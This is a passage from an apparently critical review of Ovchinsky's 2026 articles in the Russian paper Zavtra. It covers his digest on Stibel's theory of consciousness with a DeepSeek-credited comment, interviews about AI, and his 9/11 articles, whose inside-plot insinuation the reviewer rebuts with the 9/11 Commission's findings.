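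Xi also claims to know where the future lies, and he has a state to bring it about. Kinstler's question to Zuckerberg and Altman would apply well to him too. *Zavtra* asks in one subheading whether Silicon Valley should have the future and in another presents Xi's plan as a wish coming true. Two subheadings are far from enough to show that Ovchinsky wants Russia to copy the Chinese model.

### A chatbot as commentator

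*ИИ и сознание* (AI and Consciousness), dated 4 October, retells a Popular Mechanics report on a theory that the technology writer Jeff Stibel published in the journal *Frontiers in Neuroscience*. The article also contains a long critical comment, but Ovchinsky credits it to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

Stibel separates cognition, which is building an accurate model of the world, from control, which is everything an organism does to stay viable. Control has three levels. A bacterium has the lowest, because its membrane separates it from its surroundings. The middle level balances competing needs such as hunger and exhaustion, but only locally. At the highest level, which the Russian text calls *uregulirovanie* (roughly "settlement"), an organism resolves conflicts across all its functions at once, with its survival at stake. Stibel holds that consciousness consists of this settlement rather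 than resulting from it.

If he is right, a language model could grow far more capable without becoming conscious, because better cognition does not by itself produce control. He doesn't rule out conscious machines, but they would have to maintain themselves on limited resources and live with the consequences of their actions. He proposes six tests. In one, experimenters would hold sensory input steady while increasing conflict or delay, and look for stronger conscious involvement.

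The DeepSeek comment accepts the distinction between intelligence and consciousness but objects that Stibel never explains why settling a conflict should feel like anything. Philosophers have long raised this reasonable objection against almost every theory that equates consciousness with a function. The comment also describes the proposed tests as too vague to confirm the theory.

None of this is Ovchinsky's stated view. He deserves credit for labelling the comment, but it appears without the question that produced it, and a chatbot's answer depends a good deal on how the user asks. DeepSeek is also an odd source on this subject. Developers train chatbots in how to describe themselves, so a chatbot's output that language models have no goals or fear of death is weak evidence that they have none. Ovchinsky could have given his own answer to the question in the subheading, whether fear of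 a "machine uprising" is justified.

Other contributors to *Zavtra* give their opinions directly. In *Опасная метафора* (A Dangerous Metaphor), an interview of 3 December, Vardan Bagdasaryan denies that artificial intelligence exists. He thinks the phrase wrongly gives a human quality to a technical system, and that people are declining morally and intellectually while their machines improve. Vasily Gromov, a mathematician whom Alexei Goncharov interviewed for *Языковые модели* (Language Models) on 19 November, wants compulsory labels showing whether a person, a machine or both wrote a text. Ovchinsky's treatment of the DeepSeek comment would meet that standard. The paper also runs ordinary news about AI, such as Alexei Ivanov's report on Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September because he feared that the industry's race could kill everyone. Ovchinsky's digests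 give Russian readers a long and fairly detailed account of what Americans are arguing about, with much less Russian opinion than the interviews contain.

### The 11 September articles

One article from these months does open in his own voice. In *25 лет трагедии 11 сентября* (25 Years since the Tragedy of 11 September), published on 9 September, Ovchinsky (2026) complains about pompous ceremonies, exhibitions and musicals. He writes that nobody mentions the main mystery of the past 25 years, which is whether a group of religious terrorists under Osama bin Laden attacked America or whether it was an internal plot in the United States. According to the subheading, nobody wants to tell the truth.

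He presents a plot as one of two serious possibilities, without asserting that there was one, and offers no evidence for it where he raises it. The article then lists the commemorations.

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry that Congress and the White House set up in late 2002, reported in 2004 that al-Qaeda carried out the attacks. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed proposed the plan, bin Laden approved it, and nineteen men hijacked four airliners. Bin Laden claimed responsibility in a video that October. A criminologist who wants to reopen a case with a confession and named perpetrators ought to bring some evidence rather than cite the length of time since the crime.

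The same article contains a much better example of official deceit. On 8 September the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, announced the release of more than 170,000 pages of records on air quality after the attacks. They show that city officials knew the air near the site was unsafe while they were reassuring the public. Mamdani said that illnesses connected with the attacks had killed more people than the attacks themselves. Ovchinsky reports this, but his opening lists the anger over polluted air among the distractions from the supposed mystery.

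Five days later, Ovchinsky (2026) published *Спецслужбы США после 11 сентября* (US Intelligence Services after 11 September), a digest that undercuts his own question. It retells a report from the American site Nextgov/FCW that treats the attacks throughout as al-Qaeda's work. Michael Morell, President George W. Bush's intelligence briefer at the time, recalls that a little over a month before the attacks he presented a report on bin Laden's determination to strike inside the United States. That report set out al-Qaeda's intention but not the time, place or method.

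The people in that digest disagree about why the agencies failed to stop the attack. Morell mainly blames a shortage of resources for collecting intelligence. The commission put more weight on missed chances to share or act on what the agencies already knew.
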